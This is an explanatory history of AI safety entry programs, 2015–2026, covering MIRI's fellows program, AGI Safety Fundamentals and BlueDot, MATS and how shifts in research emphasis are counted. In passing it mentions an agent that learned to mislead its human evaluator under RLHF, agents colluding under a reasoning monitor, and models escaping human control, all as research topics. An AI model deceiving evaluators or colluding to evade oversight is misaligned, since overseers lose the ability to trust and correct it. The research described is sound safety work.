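# How the research emphasis of AI safety entry programs changed, 2015 to 2026

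## What are entry programs, and how is a shift in emphasis measured?

AI safety entry programs are courses, retreats, camps and fellowships that bring newcomers into research on preventing harm from advanced AI. They last from a few days to several months, and most are free. One of the earliest began in July 2015, when the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, held a three-week summer program for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group working on the mathematics of ideal reasoning agents. CFAR would hold the program only if it found 14 good participants. Eleven years later, MATS, the largest technical fellowship, announced a cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors (*Summer 2026*).

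The programs' subjects changed along with their size. The first programs taught agent foundations and decision theory, while later ones turned to experiments on trained models, tests for dangerous abilities, and law and policy. A program's research emphasis is the way it divides its places, projects or teaching time among such areas. Changes in emphasis are hard to measure because programs differ in who chooses the topics, and because two reasonable ways of counting the same cohort can give very different results.

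### Who sets the content

When a single research institute runs a retreat, the institute chooses the subject. MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) described the purpose of the second MIRI Summer Fellows Program as helping new researchers contribute to MIRI's own technical agenda. By the fifth program, in August 2019, participants spent two weeks learning MIRI's view of the problem and working on open questions with its staff. If a retreat like this changes subject, the most likely reason is that the institute changed its own focus, so the change is little evidence of a shift elsewhere.

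In a taught course, whoever writes the curriculum decides what participants study. AGI Safety Fundamentals (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks) grew out of reading groups at Cambridge in 2021. All participants covered the same material over eight weeks, meeting weekly for an hour and a half in groups of four to six with a facilitator. The team behind the course set up BlueDot Impact to concentrate on teaching, according to *Announcing BlueDot Impact*. BlueDot Impact's *About us* dates the founding to 2022 and puts the number of people trained by 2026 above 10,000. Because a course needs facilitators but not a senior researcher with time to supervise each newcomer, one author can redirect hundreds of people by changing the readings.

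Mentored fellowships pair newcomers with established researchers, and the research topic comes from that pairing. The best-known is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). Its first full-scale cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. MATS's *Winter 2026* defines two terms that much of the later evidence depends on. A stream is one mentor or mentor team with a research agenda, together with the fellows who join it, and a track is a broad research area containing several streams. Applicants choose among streams much as they would among PhD supervisors.

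Four other fellowships work on variations of this plan:

- SPAR (Supervised Program for Alignment Research) offers remote, part-time projects lasting three months. It had reached its fifth round, as *Introducing Kairos* records, when the new organisation Kairos adopted it, and agucova (2024), in *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR!*, dates the handover to the spring 2025 round.
- Pivotal began as the fellowship of the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative. It took its present name in 2024, when *Announcing the Pivotal Research Fellowship* (2024) invited applications for a fourth edition, in London.
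- ERA runs a fellowship in Cambridge that started under a university initiative founded in April 2021. *Announcing ERA* describes the move to a separate nonprofit for 2023, when the program still covered threats to humanity's survival in general.
- GovAI, a governance research group that began at Oxford, launched its fellowship in 2019. GovAI received over 250 applications that year and took five summer fellows.

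Programs differ in how much control mentors have over the research topic. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* gives fellows two weeks to explore the field before they choose their own topic with a supervisor's advice. Pivotal has moved toward more mentor control. It used to select fellows and then look for mentors to match, until *Applications Open* (2025) introduced a "mentor-first" system, in which people apply directly to named researchers. After such a change, the mentor list probably predicts a cohort's topics better than before, even if nobody at the program has changed their mind about which topics matter.

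The last arrangement is the camp built around project leads. AI Safety Camp held its first edition in Gran Canaria in April 2018, where participants proposed ideas and formed five teams around the most popular. It now runs online, and project leads propose the ideas and recruit their own teams. AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* lists 27 public projects for January to April 2026, at ten hours a week. Leads need some research experience, but a year of a PhD is enough. The organisers write in *Funding case AI Safety Camp* that they are not competing with other programs for scarce mentor time. This makes the camp a useful comparison, because senior researchers' time is not the main constraint on its projects.

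Most of these programs are still running. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists an upcoming intake in November 2026 for MATS, ERA, GovAI, BlueDot and AI Safety Camp.

### What newcomers work on

Agent foundations uses mathematics and philosophy to study how to describe an ideal reasoning agent. MIRI's retreats drew on the agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). One problem in that agenda is "ontology identification". Suppose someone gives a machine the goal of making diamond and defines diamond by its atomic structure. The machine's own model of the world may be a program with nothing labelled "atom", or it may rest on quantum physics. The problem is to determine which parts of that model count as diamond. A newcomer would work on this with definitions and proofs, and would not need to train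 a model.

The same agenda covers logical uncertainty, which concerns how to reason well with limited powers of deduction, such as how confident an agent should be about a distant digit of pi that it has not computed. It also covers decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, where the difficult cases involve agents that others can predict or copy. For example, a program playing a game against an exact copy of itself cannot sensibly treat the copy's move as independent of its own, and standard ways of calculating the best choice handle this badly.

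Empirical machine learning safety, which some writers call prosaic alignment, uses experiments on trained models. For example, one team at the 2018 camp wrote code to contribute to Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated environments that test whether a learning agent behaves safely. The term, used broadly, covers most technical work in later programs, so organisers usually split it further.

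Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and its mechanistic branch tries to find the exact computations. For example, a team at AI Safety Camp in 2026 set out to detect whether a language model is reasoning about an immediate reply or a plan over years. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. Another team at the same camp planned to measure leading models' preferences and rank those preferences by priority, with special attention to goals that would matter if a model escaped human control. Oversight and control covers research on supervising models and limiting the harm they can cause. In one project at the camp, AI agents play market games while a human or AI overseer reads their written reasoning and tries to catch them colluding.

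Governance is research on laws, institutions and policies for AI. A SPAR project from spring 2026 compares the safety frameworks of the main AI companies, looks for differences in their risk thresholds, and proposes a common version. Technical governance is the part of this research that needs technical skill. One camp team is simulating a market in permits for large training runs, in which the regulator sees only some of what the companies do. ERA uses the label broadly enough to include a fellow's work on "reliance drills" for monitoring how far people depend on AI (*Our Fellows*).

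These categories overlap. One stream in MATS's *Stream overview* is labeled as misalignment science, AI control and monitoring, and capability and propensity evaluations. MATS's *Policy and Governance* counts some work on evaluations and standards as governance. A newcomer's project could therefore be classified as evaluations in one program, while the same work is classified as control or policy in another.

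### Three explanations, and what each predicts

The simplest explanation for the change is that programs followed the field. Research groups published agendas, meaning stated sets of problems and methods, and programs then offered places to work on them. If so, a program's mix of places should shift a cohort or more after an agenda is published. GovAI published its research agenda in 2018 and opened its fellowship the next year, and MIRI's agenda came out the year before its first retreat. Both cases are weak evidence, because an organisation that writes the agenda and also runs the program is almost certain to publish the agenda first. Stronger evidence would be a program with no agenda of its own taking up an outside group's problems soon after that group published them.

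Programs may instead have led established groups, in which case newcomers' projects on a topic would appear before any established group had an agenda or a team for it. Dates alone cannot show this, since two groups may reach the same idea separately. There should also be evidence linking the project to the later work, such as an agenda that builds on the project or a research group that former participants founded.

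Programs may instead have taught whatever their available mentors worked on. If so, places should shift toward a mentor's research area in the cohort the mentor joins and shift back when the mentor leaves, even if the relevant agenda has been public for years. Two fellowships running in the same summer with different mentors should have different mixes of research areas. Courses and camps, which rely less on mentors, should follow some other pattern.

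A program can follow the field, track its mentors and lead the field on the same topic. Mentors usually arrive with an agenda, so following the field and tracking the mentors will often look identical. For example, a researcher might publish an agenda in spring and mentor five people on it in summer, one of whom finds something that becomes the basis of a new agenda the following year. The program would then have done all three within about eighteen months. Cases where these events happen separately are more informative. If a topic has a well-known agenda and courses teach it, but mentored fellowships do little work on it until a mentor arrives, then the supply of mentors explains growth that the agenda alone did not produce.

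An outside organisation may also influence research agendas and entry programs at the same time. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, is the obvious candidate. GovAI thanked it for supporting its research, Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 for MATS in its early days, and Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risk Alliance Cambridge AI Fellowship* records £809,000 for ERA. If a funder like this becomes more interested in one area, research groups may write agendas for it and programs may open places in it during the same year, without either having influenced the other. Employers could have a similar effect. The 2026 MATS cohort worked with Anthropic's Alignment Science team and the UK's AI Security Institute, among others, and these organisations hire researchers as well as mentoring them. Newcomers who want jobs have reason to pick the topics that employers are hiring for, even if published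 agendas emphasise other topics.

*A genealogy of AI safety*, which compiles 323 documented events across 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026, finds that funding and research attention rarely coincide and that one tends to trail the other by years. Because the lags are so long, the appearance of an agenda twelve months before a program changes its emphasis is only weak evidence that the agenda caused the change.

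### Ways of counting

No available measure works for every program. Counting curriculum weeks suits courses, but it is crude. The late-2021 version of AGI Safety Fundamentals put interpretability and MIRI's mathematical agenda into a single week on "other paradigms", so counting weeks doesn't show which got more time. The number of mentors in each area is easy to find in a program's public list, and it measures the supply of mentoring. The number of participants in each area comes closest to measuring how newcomers spend their time, but it requires organisers to publish admissions by area. Projects can be counted for camps and for SPAR, but programs advertise them before anyone has joined, and some may never fill.

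Talks at the end of a program reflect finished work, but one talk can involve several areas. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 52% of presentations "featured" interpretability, which does not necessarily mean that half of the participants had joined interpretability streams.

The measures can give very different results, as a hypothetical fellowship with ten mentors shows. Nine of the mentors work on topics other than interpretability and take two participants each, and each of those 18 participants does a separate project. The tenth works on interpretability and takes twelve participants, in four teams of three. The next year the same ten mentors return, but the interpretability mentor is busy and takes only one team of three.

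| Interpretability's share of | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Mentors | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Participants | 12 of 30 (40%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| Projects | 4 of 22 (18%) | 1 of 19 (5%) |

A count of participants would show a collapse even though a count of mentors would show no change. Both counts would be accurate, but neither shows whether newcomers had lost interest in interpretability, because the whole change came from one person's schedule.

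This risk varies with the size of streams. MATS had more than four fellows per mentor in summer 2022 and 1.2 in summer 2026, so one popular mentor could skew the early cohorts much more than the recent ones. But in the recent cohorts, several mentors may share a stream, and counting mentors then exaggerates that stream's weight.

Growth in cohort size also makes a shift in emphasis harder to measure. If an area had 10 of 31 places in one cohort and 20 of 120 in a later one, its share would have fallen by almost half while the number of people entering it doubled. Whether that counts as a decline depends on whether the question is about a program's priorities or the supply of researchers to the area.

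Finally, the categories themselves change. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026) lists seven tracks, two of them new: biosecurity, and founding and field-building. *SPAR Spring 2026* also added biosecurity, in a round of more than 130 projects. A new category lowers every older area's percentage, even if each area keeps the same number of places. Removing categories raises the percentages of those that remain. ERA limited its 2024 fellowship to AI safety and governance (*Announcing the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2024*, 2024), so AI's share rose to 100%, whether or not its AI fellows were studying anything different from the year before.

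## Why did the first programs teach agent foundations?

MIRI designed the first programs with CFAR, supplied researchers to teach in them, and hired some of the participants. Its own research in 2015 followed the agent foundations agenda, so the programs taught that. It is harder to explain why MIRI's summer program still offered newcomers crash courses in reflection, logical uncertainty and decision theory in 2018, two years after MIRI had moved half its research team to a machine learning agenda.

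### The summer fellows program

The organisers of the 2015 MIRI Summer Fellows Program described it as a last-minute idea. They thought nobody could have planned it a year earlier, because AI risk had only just become a respectable topic. Mathematicians who would once have been hard to interest were now applying. Malo Bourgon (2016), MIRI's chief operating officer, linked the growing interest to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and to a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in 2015. MIRI's research team grew from three people to six that year. The organisers wanted fellows with mathematical aptitude and knowledge but set no formal prerequisites.

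The second edition is the best documented. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), it lasted 16 days and had 14 attendees, who ranged from undergraduates and startup founders to assistant professors. They began with a four-day CFAR retreat on reasoning skills, followed by a rest day. They then took a two-day course in MIRI's research agenda and spent three days working together on research topics, much as at a MIRI research workshop. After another day off, they spent three days practicing forecasting in the style of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, meeting one-to-one with MIRI researchers, discussing how to think like someone securing a system against attack, and planning future research.

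That makes twelve working days, with five spent on MIRI's research and four on rationality training. Two days is very little time to teach mathematical logic, so fellows who went on to contribute probably already knew much of the mathematics or learned it afterwards.

### Why MIRI chose these problems

Soares and Fallenstein gave four criteria for the problems in the 2014 agenda. They wanted problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were working on, that would help make AI safe in particular rather than more capable, and that nobody could safely hand over to an AI system later. They considered program verification, the use of proofs to check that software does what its designers intended, to be crucial, but left it out because an active research community was already studying it. By the same criterion, MIRI had little reason to teach newcomers about problems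 that ordinary machine learning research was likely to solve.

Soares and Fallenstein also argued for starting with theory. In a 2002 experiment, researchers used an evolutionary search algorithm to build an oscillator, and it turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that solution. Soares and Fallenstein concluded that testing alone could not justify trust in a system much smarter than its designers, and that the designers would also need a precise account of the problem it was meant to solve. They compared this to chess, where programmers needed the idea of searching a tree of moves before they could judge any practical shortcut.

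Soares and Fallenstein accepted that engineers have often built things first and understood them later, but thought this order was too dangerous when mistakes could kill people. In 2016, Open Philanthropy disagreed with MIRI about the value of its research, partly because MIRI was more pessimistic about making AI safe with existing techniques.

Logical uncertainty was the fastest-moving topic on the agenda when the second group of fellows arrived. Bourgon's review describes two requirements for reasoning about an unfinished computation. If two claims exclude each other, such as "this computation outputs a 3" and "this computation outputs a 7", their probabilities should add up to no more than 1. The probabilities should also respond to patterns, so that someone who has seen enough digits of pi comes to expect 8s and 3s equally often, even without a proof. In 2015 MIRI found one algorithm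 for each requirement, but the two methods seemed incompatible. The obvious next step was to find a single algorithm that met both requirements.

Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, concerns an agent that builds a smarter successor. The agent cannot check what the successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. The agent therefore needs a more abstract reason to trust the successor, and it is hard to say what would count as one.

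### A problem about two programs

A problem from decision theory shows what the work was like. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In one version, the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code before choosing. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would fail to cooperate with the same algorithm written in a different programming language.

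*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presented a less fragile approach. The paper's simplest useful program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only when the opponent is guaranteed to cooperate too.

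Two FairBots cooperate when they play each other, even though each must first find a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem.

P stands for "both FairBots cooperate" and □P for "there is a proof of P". Löb's theorem states that if a proof system can prove □P → P ("if there is a proof of P, then P is true"), it can prove P. If a proof of P exists, both FairBots' searches will find it and both programs will cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can establish this from the source code alone, so it proves □P → P and, by Löb's theorem, P. The proof that each FairBot searches for therefore exists, and both cooperate.

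The theorem seems to produce a proof from nothing, so it is worth seeing why it holds. A standard tool of logic, the diagonal lemma, lets us construct a sentence A that is equivalent to "if A is provable, then P". The system can then reason as follows:

- A implies (□A → P), by construction. So if A is provable, then (□A → P) is provable too: □A → □(□A → P).
- If A is provable, then the fact that it is provable is itself provable: □A → □□A.
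- Together these give □A → □P.
- We assumed □P → P, so □A → P.
- But □A → P is equivalent to A, so the system has now proved A. It can therefore prove □A as well, and P follows.

The MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant thanked many participants in the 2018 summer program for testing the problems he published that November in *Fixed Point Exercises*. *Diagonalization Fixed Point Exercises* includes the proof of Löb's theorem. Garrabrant acknowledged that the exercises had no direct connection to AI safety, but he recommended them as preparation for thinking about agent foundations.

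*Fixed Point Discussion* lists cooperation between programs and an obstacle to self-trust among the places where these ideas appear in MIRI's research. The obstacle arises when an agent wants to approve a successor that acts only when it can prove an action safe. The agent would like to accept that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. When both use the same logic, Löb's theorem lets the agent prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe on its own, which defeats the purpose of building a smarter successor.

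A real program cannot search for proofs forever, and the FairBot result did not show whether cooperation would survive a time limit. Andrew Critch, who joined MIRI in September 2015, proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources and showed that a wide range of such programs can still cooperate without being exploitable. That autumn, Critch and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a MIRI research associate, taught related material in a ten-week seminar at the University of California, Berkeley. MIRI's *PDTAI* (2015), short for provability, decision theory and artificial intelligence, concerns how an agent should behave if it comes across a proof about its own behaviour, or if it can create new agents to support or replace it. These questions were close to the organisers' own research, so the seminar fits the mentor and agenda explanations equally well.

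### Did the program follow MIRI into machine learning?

In May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced a second agenda, on what would happen if techniques similar to present-day machine learning led to AGI. Jessica Taylor, Critch and Patrick LaVictoire, half of the research team, planned to spend most of their time on it for at least a year. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out the agenda's eight areas.

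One of these areas was recognising ambiguity. Suppose someone trains a classifier to recognise tanks, but every photograph of a tank shows a cloudy day and every photograph without one shows a sunny day. A picture of a tank in sunshine could belong to either class, so the classifier should detect the ambiguity and refer the picture to its operators. Another area was "conservative concepts". A system trained on 100 examples of burritos should make ordinary burritos, not tiny ones that are cheaper and still technically count.

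These are recognisably machine learning problems, but MIRI intended to approach most of them with theory. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) compares the agenda with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research proposal from the same year led by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah at Google Brain. Amodei and Olah's group wanted to study practical problems in existing systems empirically. MIRI's new agenda focused less on present-day systems, and MIRI (2016) described its aim as developing formal models and theoretical tools. So even a summer program that followed the new agenda would have had newcomers doing more mathematics than experiments.

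Machine learning did come up at MIRI's other event that summer, a new colloquium that MIRI had announced in March, before it released the second agenda. MIRI held the colloquium with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute from 27 May to 17 June 2016, and more than 50 people from 25 institutions attended. The four weekend workshops covered transparency, robustness and error tolerance, preference specification, and agent models and multi-agent dilemmas. The workshop on preferences attracted the most activity. Some attendees wrote test environments for OpenAI's Gym, a toolkit for training and comparing learning agents, including some about whether people can safely interrupt an agent. Taylor also gave a talk on the second agenda, and a version of the talk appears in MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017).

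The fellows program was due to begin two days after the colloquium ended. MIRI had promised fellows a crash course on its active projects, which by June included the machine learning agenda, so the two-day course may well have covered both machine learning and agent foundations. It is therefore only a guess that in 2016 MIRI discussed machine learning with established scientists and kept agent foundations for newcomers.

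The 2018 edition is better evidence. CFAR and MIRI called it the AI Summer Fellows Program and ran it from 27 June to 14 July, with room for 20 to 24 participants. The announcement, *AI Summer Fellows Program*, lists four skills: CFAR's reasoning techniques, careful thinking about philosophically confusing questions, forecasting, and technical research. For technical research, it offers crash courses in reflection, logical uncertainty and decision theory. All three subjects come from the 2014 agenda, and none of the eight machine learning areas appears. Reflection is a surprising choice, because MIRI had made Vingean reflection a lower priority in August 2016. It had seen no major theoretical breakthrough there since 2012 and was less confident of finding more easy results. The course may have used "reflection" more broadly, but the teaching seems to have changed more slowly than the research.

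Another possible explanation is that the change of 2016 didn't last long enough to reach newcomers. Taylor's group had committed to the machine learning agenda for "at least the next year", and MIRI may no longer have been dividing its time equally by mid-2018. If so, the course could have matched MIRI's research that summer. Under either explanation, MIRI's adoption of a machine learning agenda did not lead to a lasting machine learning course.

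The dates also suggest that machine learning researchers were not the main audience. A commenter on *AI Summer Fellows Program Applications Open* (2018) said they would have been interested in attending, but the program clashed with three major AI conferences. The organisers replied that academic calendars and staff availability had left them little choice, and promised to consider the conferences when scheduling the next year's program.

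The fifth edition, in August 2019, was larger and somewhat broader. CFAR's *August Newsletter* (2019) reports that 31 participants heard Critch and Paul Christiano, a researcher with a different approach to the problem, describe their own agendas. CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* (2019) says the program would give participants a grounding in the field's main disagreements as well as in MIRI's view. The organisers still aimed the program at people interested in "embedded agency", the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. This continues a line of work from the 2014 agenda.

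The attendees' own writing shows more directly what they were thinking about. On 22 August everyone had a whole day to write blog posts, which Pace (2019) collected in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019*. Several titles could have come from the first retreat, including "Markets are Universal for Logical Induction" and "Logical Counterfactuals and Proposition graphs". Two more, "Time Travel, AI and Transparent Newcomb" and "Thoughts from a Two Boxer", refer to a classic decision theory puzzle about an agent whose choice someone has already predicted. But MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) also highlighted Daniel Kokotajlo's post on whether a gradual AI takeoff could still give one group a decisive advantage, and Evan Hubinger's on a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility, roughly an AI system's willingness to let people correct it. The range of questions had clearly widened, though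 mostly to other conceptual work rather than experiments on trained models. Titles are a crude measure of this, however, and the collection includes at least one post by MIRI's own staff.

### Recruitment and the workshops for programmers

MIRI's need for staff probably helped to keep the content close to its own research. The 2015 program produced one full-time and two part-time MIRI researchers, a large addition to such a small group. Bourgon says that summer's events led to job offers for Garrabrant and Mihály Bárász, so Garrabrant was presumably the full-time recruit. Abram Demski, already a MIRI research associate, attended both the colloquium and the fellows program in 2016 and had accepted a research post by August. MIRI was then looking for people with strong mathematical intuitions and a talent for formalising difficult problems. Three days of joint research on the agenda would have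 shown staff who had these abilities. MIRI maintained that the main purpose was teaching, which hardly conflicted with recruiting.

When MIRI wanted programmers, it helped create a different program. In early 2018, CFAR held two workshops on rationality and AI risk for programmers, according to its *May Newsletter*. These grew into AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of about nine workshops a year that CFAR ran with MIRI. Each workshop lasted four or five days, had around 15 participants, and emphasized computer science more than the summer program did. According to MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, many participants came from the functional programming community, whose members write software in a style close to mathematics.

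CFAR (2019) described the curriculum as roughly half rationality and half material about the alignment problem, including approaches from outside MIRI such as Christiano's. MIRI had hired six graduates by December 2019, and graduates had also gone to other employers, including OpenAI's alignment team. Twelve had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, and CFAR believed that the workshops had played a real part in nine of those cases. These are CFAR's own estimates, from a post that also asked for donations, and CFAR admitted that neither it nor the participants could be very confident about what would have happened without the workshops.

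For some participants, the workshop was part of a job application. In *AIRCS Workshop*, Arthur describes applying to MIRI after a career in logic and automata theory. He took a quiz, had two calls with a researcher, completed a paid two-day programming task and flew to California for the workshop. Staff there encouraged participants to be open about their feelings, which he found awkward while being assessed for a job. MIRI rejected him, and its recruiter confirmed that the workshop had been the deciding factor. Anna Salamon of CFAR replied that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting program for MIRI and that the organisers hoped participants would go on to a variety of safety careers.

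The last workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020, and they did not resume once vaccines for the pandemic were available. In October 2021 Salamon, who had helped to run them, wrote that the main reason was that MIRI had discontinued the research programs for which it needed recruits. MIRI had paid the workshops' direct costs and lent researchers in order to find those recruits. Salamon added that she would like to run similar events if other groups would fund them or lend researchers. MIRI later planned another fellowship, for early 2026, but its subject was technical governance (yams, peterbarnett and colleagues, 2025, *Announcing*).

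## How did courses and bootcamps turn newcomers toward machine learning?

AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course run by EA Cambridge (2021), approached AI safety mainly through deep learning, the technique behind modern language models. By late 2021, almost two years after the last AIRCS workshop, around 150 people had taken part in the course's latest round. EA Cambridge is a local group in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with limited resources. Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, wrote the curriculum.

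### The 2022 curriculum, week by week

Ngo revised the curriculum often. The version from late 2022 began with an optional week on machine learning, with videos on neural networks, an hour of a lecture on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and a demonstration of an OpenAI model writing a computer game. The next three weeks covered the reasons to expect AGI and to worry about it. Many of the examples in those weeks also came from trained models. In one experiment, an agent learned to play a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. It had learned the wrong goal even though it received the correct reward throughout training.

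Week 4 was about learning from humans. In the simplest method, behavioural cloning, a model imitates human demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs and a second model learns to predict their judgments. Further training then teaches the first model to produce outputs that the second rates highly. Ngo warned that this can reward deception, and cited a 2017 experiment in which an agent learned behaviour that misled the person evaluating it.

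People also can't reliably judge work that is too difficult for them, so week 5 covered attempts to break hard tasks into parts that a person can check. To summarise a book, for example, a model can summarise short passages and then summarise the summaries. In another method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Participants tried a toy version in their weekly session. Ngo described these methods as the most prominent research direction in technical safety. He added that they had less experimental support than the methods of week 4, but better arguments for why they might work on much more capable systems.

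Week 6 was entirely about interpretability. The readings started with pictures of what single neurons in an image-recognition network respond to and ended with a study of how AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, acquired human chess concepts.

Agent foundations appeared only in week 7, together with governance and careers. Everyone read an introduction to embedded agency and one of three short posts, one of which was about logical uncertainty. By Ngo's estimates, this took 25 to 30 minutes out of nearly 11 hours of core reading, or about 4%. Interpretability had 95 minutes, and weeks 4 and 5 together had three hours. By comparison, MIRI's own research took up about 40% of the working days at its 2016 summer program.

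Ngo's notes for week 7 suggest a reason for this. He told participants that agent foundations was less connected to existing systems than the other approaches, and that many people disagreed about its relevance to deep learning.

The course ended with a project of at least ten hours. Ngo's suggestions included training a neural network, reproducing a published result and looking for surprising behaviour in GPT-3. He recommended Garrabrant's fixed point exercises for people interested in agent foundations. He also suggested working out which abilities would make an AI system an existential risk and writing tests for them, although the course had no week on evaluations yet.

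As interpretability gained readings during 2022, governance lost more space than agent foundations did. In the version for January to March 2022, Ngo's overview had two readings on interpretability and two on MIRI's agent foundations agenda, which shared a week, and four on governance, which had its own week. By late 2022, interpretability had five core readings, agent foundations still had two, and governance had dropped to two. Governance was easier to cut because EA Cambridge had already published a separate governance curriculum. Three of the four interpretability readings that Ngo added dated from 2021 or 2022, so he was probably responding at least partly to new research.

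Ngo also wrote a more advanced curriculum, Alignment 201, which MATS used to train its fellows and later replaced. He first intended it for independent reading. It returned to task decomposition in its second week, included a track on the science of deep learning, and ended with a literature review or research proposal. Ngo advised readers not to assume that researchers agreed on how useful any particular direction was.

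### What BlueDot changed

The same team, renamed BlueDot Impact, ran the course from February to April 2023. The table compares five versions of the course. Each taught week or unit counts as one, split equally if its title or description covers several areas. Optional machine learning primers and weeks spent only on projects do not count.

| Area | Early 2022 | Late 2022 | Early 2023 | From June 2024 | 2026 |
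|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction and threat models | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Training and oversight | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Interpretability | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Evaluations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Robustness, control and other defences | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | ½ | ⅓ | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance | 1 | ⅓ | 1 or 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Careers | 0 | ⅓ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

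The early 2023 column has alternatives because participants had a choice. According to Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, week 7 covered governance by default, with agent foundations as the alternative. Agent foundations had become optional, but participants who chose it had about 100 minutes of readings, far more than the late 2022 course had required on the subject.

When BlueDot Impact next ran the course, in March 2024, it had no session on agent foundations. After the introductory material, the course covered RLHF, scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems on tasks that people struggle to judge), mechanistic interpretability, technical governance, and careers. BlueDot gave participants a reading guide to the topics it had left out, including agent foundations and some newer ideas. In the October 2024 guide, BlueDot explained that an eight-week part-time course could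 not cover everything. It described most of what remained in the course as "fairly empirical" research on the kinds of AI systems that exist today.

Adam Jones (2024) reported in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that many participants most enjoyed the sessions on scalable oversight and interpretability because of their technical depth. Yet an article introducing mechanistic interpretability was among the four lowest-rated readings, and less technical groups found the interpretability week difficult. In the final survey, 6% of responses asked for more technical content, and Jones added optional technical exercises to three sessions.

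The June 2024 course gained a session on robustness, unlearning and control. Robustness here means resistance to deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and unlearning means removing dangerous knowledge from a model. BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024) explains that control had fit poorly in the governance week, that participants had asked about the other two topics, and that researchers were actively working on both. BlueDot also wanted the course to have eight sessions, like most of its other courses.

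Redwood Research, a safety research group in Berkeley, published its first paper on control in December 2023. BlueDot was teaching the idea by the following March and included it in a new session in June. Because BlueDot had no research agenda of its own to promote, this is fairly good evidence that it was following the field.

BlueDot also changed the projects, which had been more about career planning in 2023. In 2024 it wanted participants to do research, because it doubted that practice at other tasks would make them better at it.

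The 2024 course included some material on evaluations that the table doesn't show. Its technical governance unit covered how to measure and reduce the risks of deploying a model, so some of what later became the evaluations unit was probably already taught there.

Governance left the technical course mainly to reduce repetition, rather than because it was considered less important. BlueDot Impact's *Modular AI safety courses proposal*, from September 2024, notes that the alignment and governance courses shared almost two-thirds of their structure and that some people who took both had complained about repetition. It proposes moving the shared introduction into a separate course and dropping the governance session from the alignment course, since participants could take the governance course afterwards.

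A bigger redesign came in 2025. BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision* (2025) attributes the timing to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model announced in December 2024 whose results surprised even experts. BlueDot interviewed more than 50 people in AI safety and concluded that its courses were not comprehensive enough. It reorganised them around "defence in depth", the principle of using several independent safeguards so that each can catch what the others miss. The framework has five layers, including one for detecting danger, which covers evaluations and interpretability, and one for constraining it, which covers alignment, control and robustness. Agent foundations is not among the example interventions in any layer.

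BlueDot Impact's 2026 course, *Technical AI Safety*, follows much the same scheme. It spends 2 hours 40 minutes on evaluations, including an hour on how one of four AI companies tests for safety, and 2 hours 35 minutes on interpretability. The table shows zero for governance because BlueDot now teaches it in a separate 25-hour course. BlueDot has no separate course on agent foundations.

Unlike agent foundations, the machine learning primer became more important over time. It was an optional week in 2022, and in June 2024 BlueDot Impact moved the primer's main content into the first session. By 2026 BlueDot expected applicants to already know how developers train and fine-tune language models, and offered a two-hour course to anyone who did not.

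### Learning to build models

AGI Safety Fundamentals did not teach programming, and in 2022 Ngo sent people who wanted practical skills to other courses. Bootcamps were starting to teach those skills. Redwood held its first ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in January 2022 with Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong. *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (Habryka and Buck, 2021) advertised three weeks of intense teaching to bring people interested in alignment up to date with machine learning engineering. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy. The organizers expected about 20 participants and had 28.

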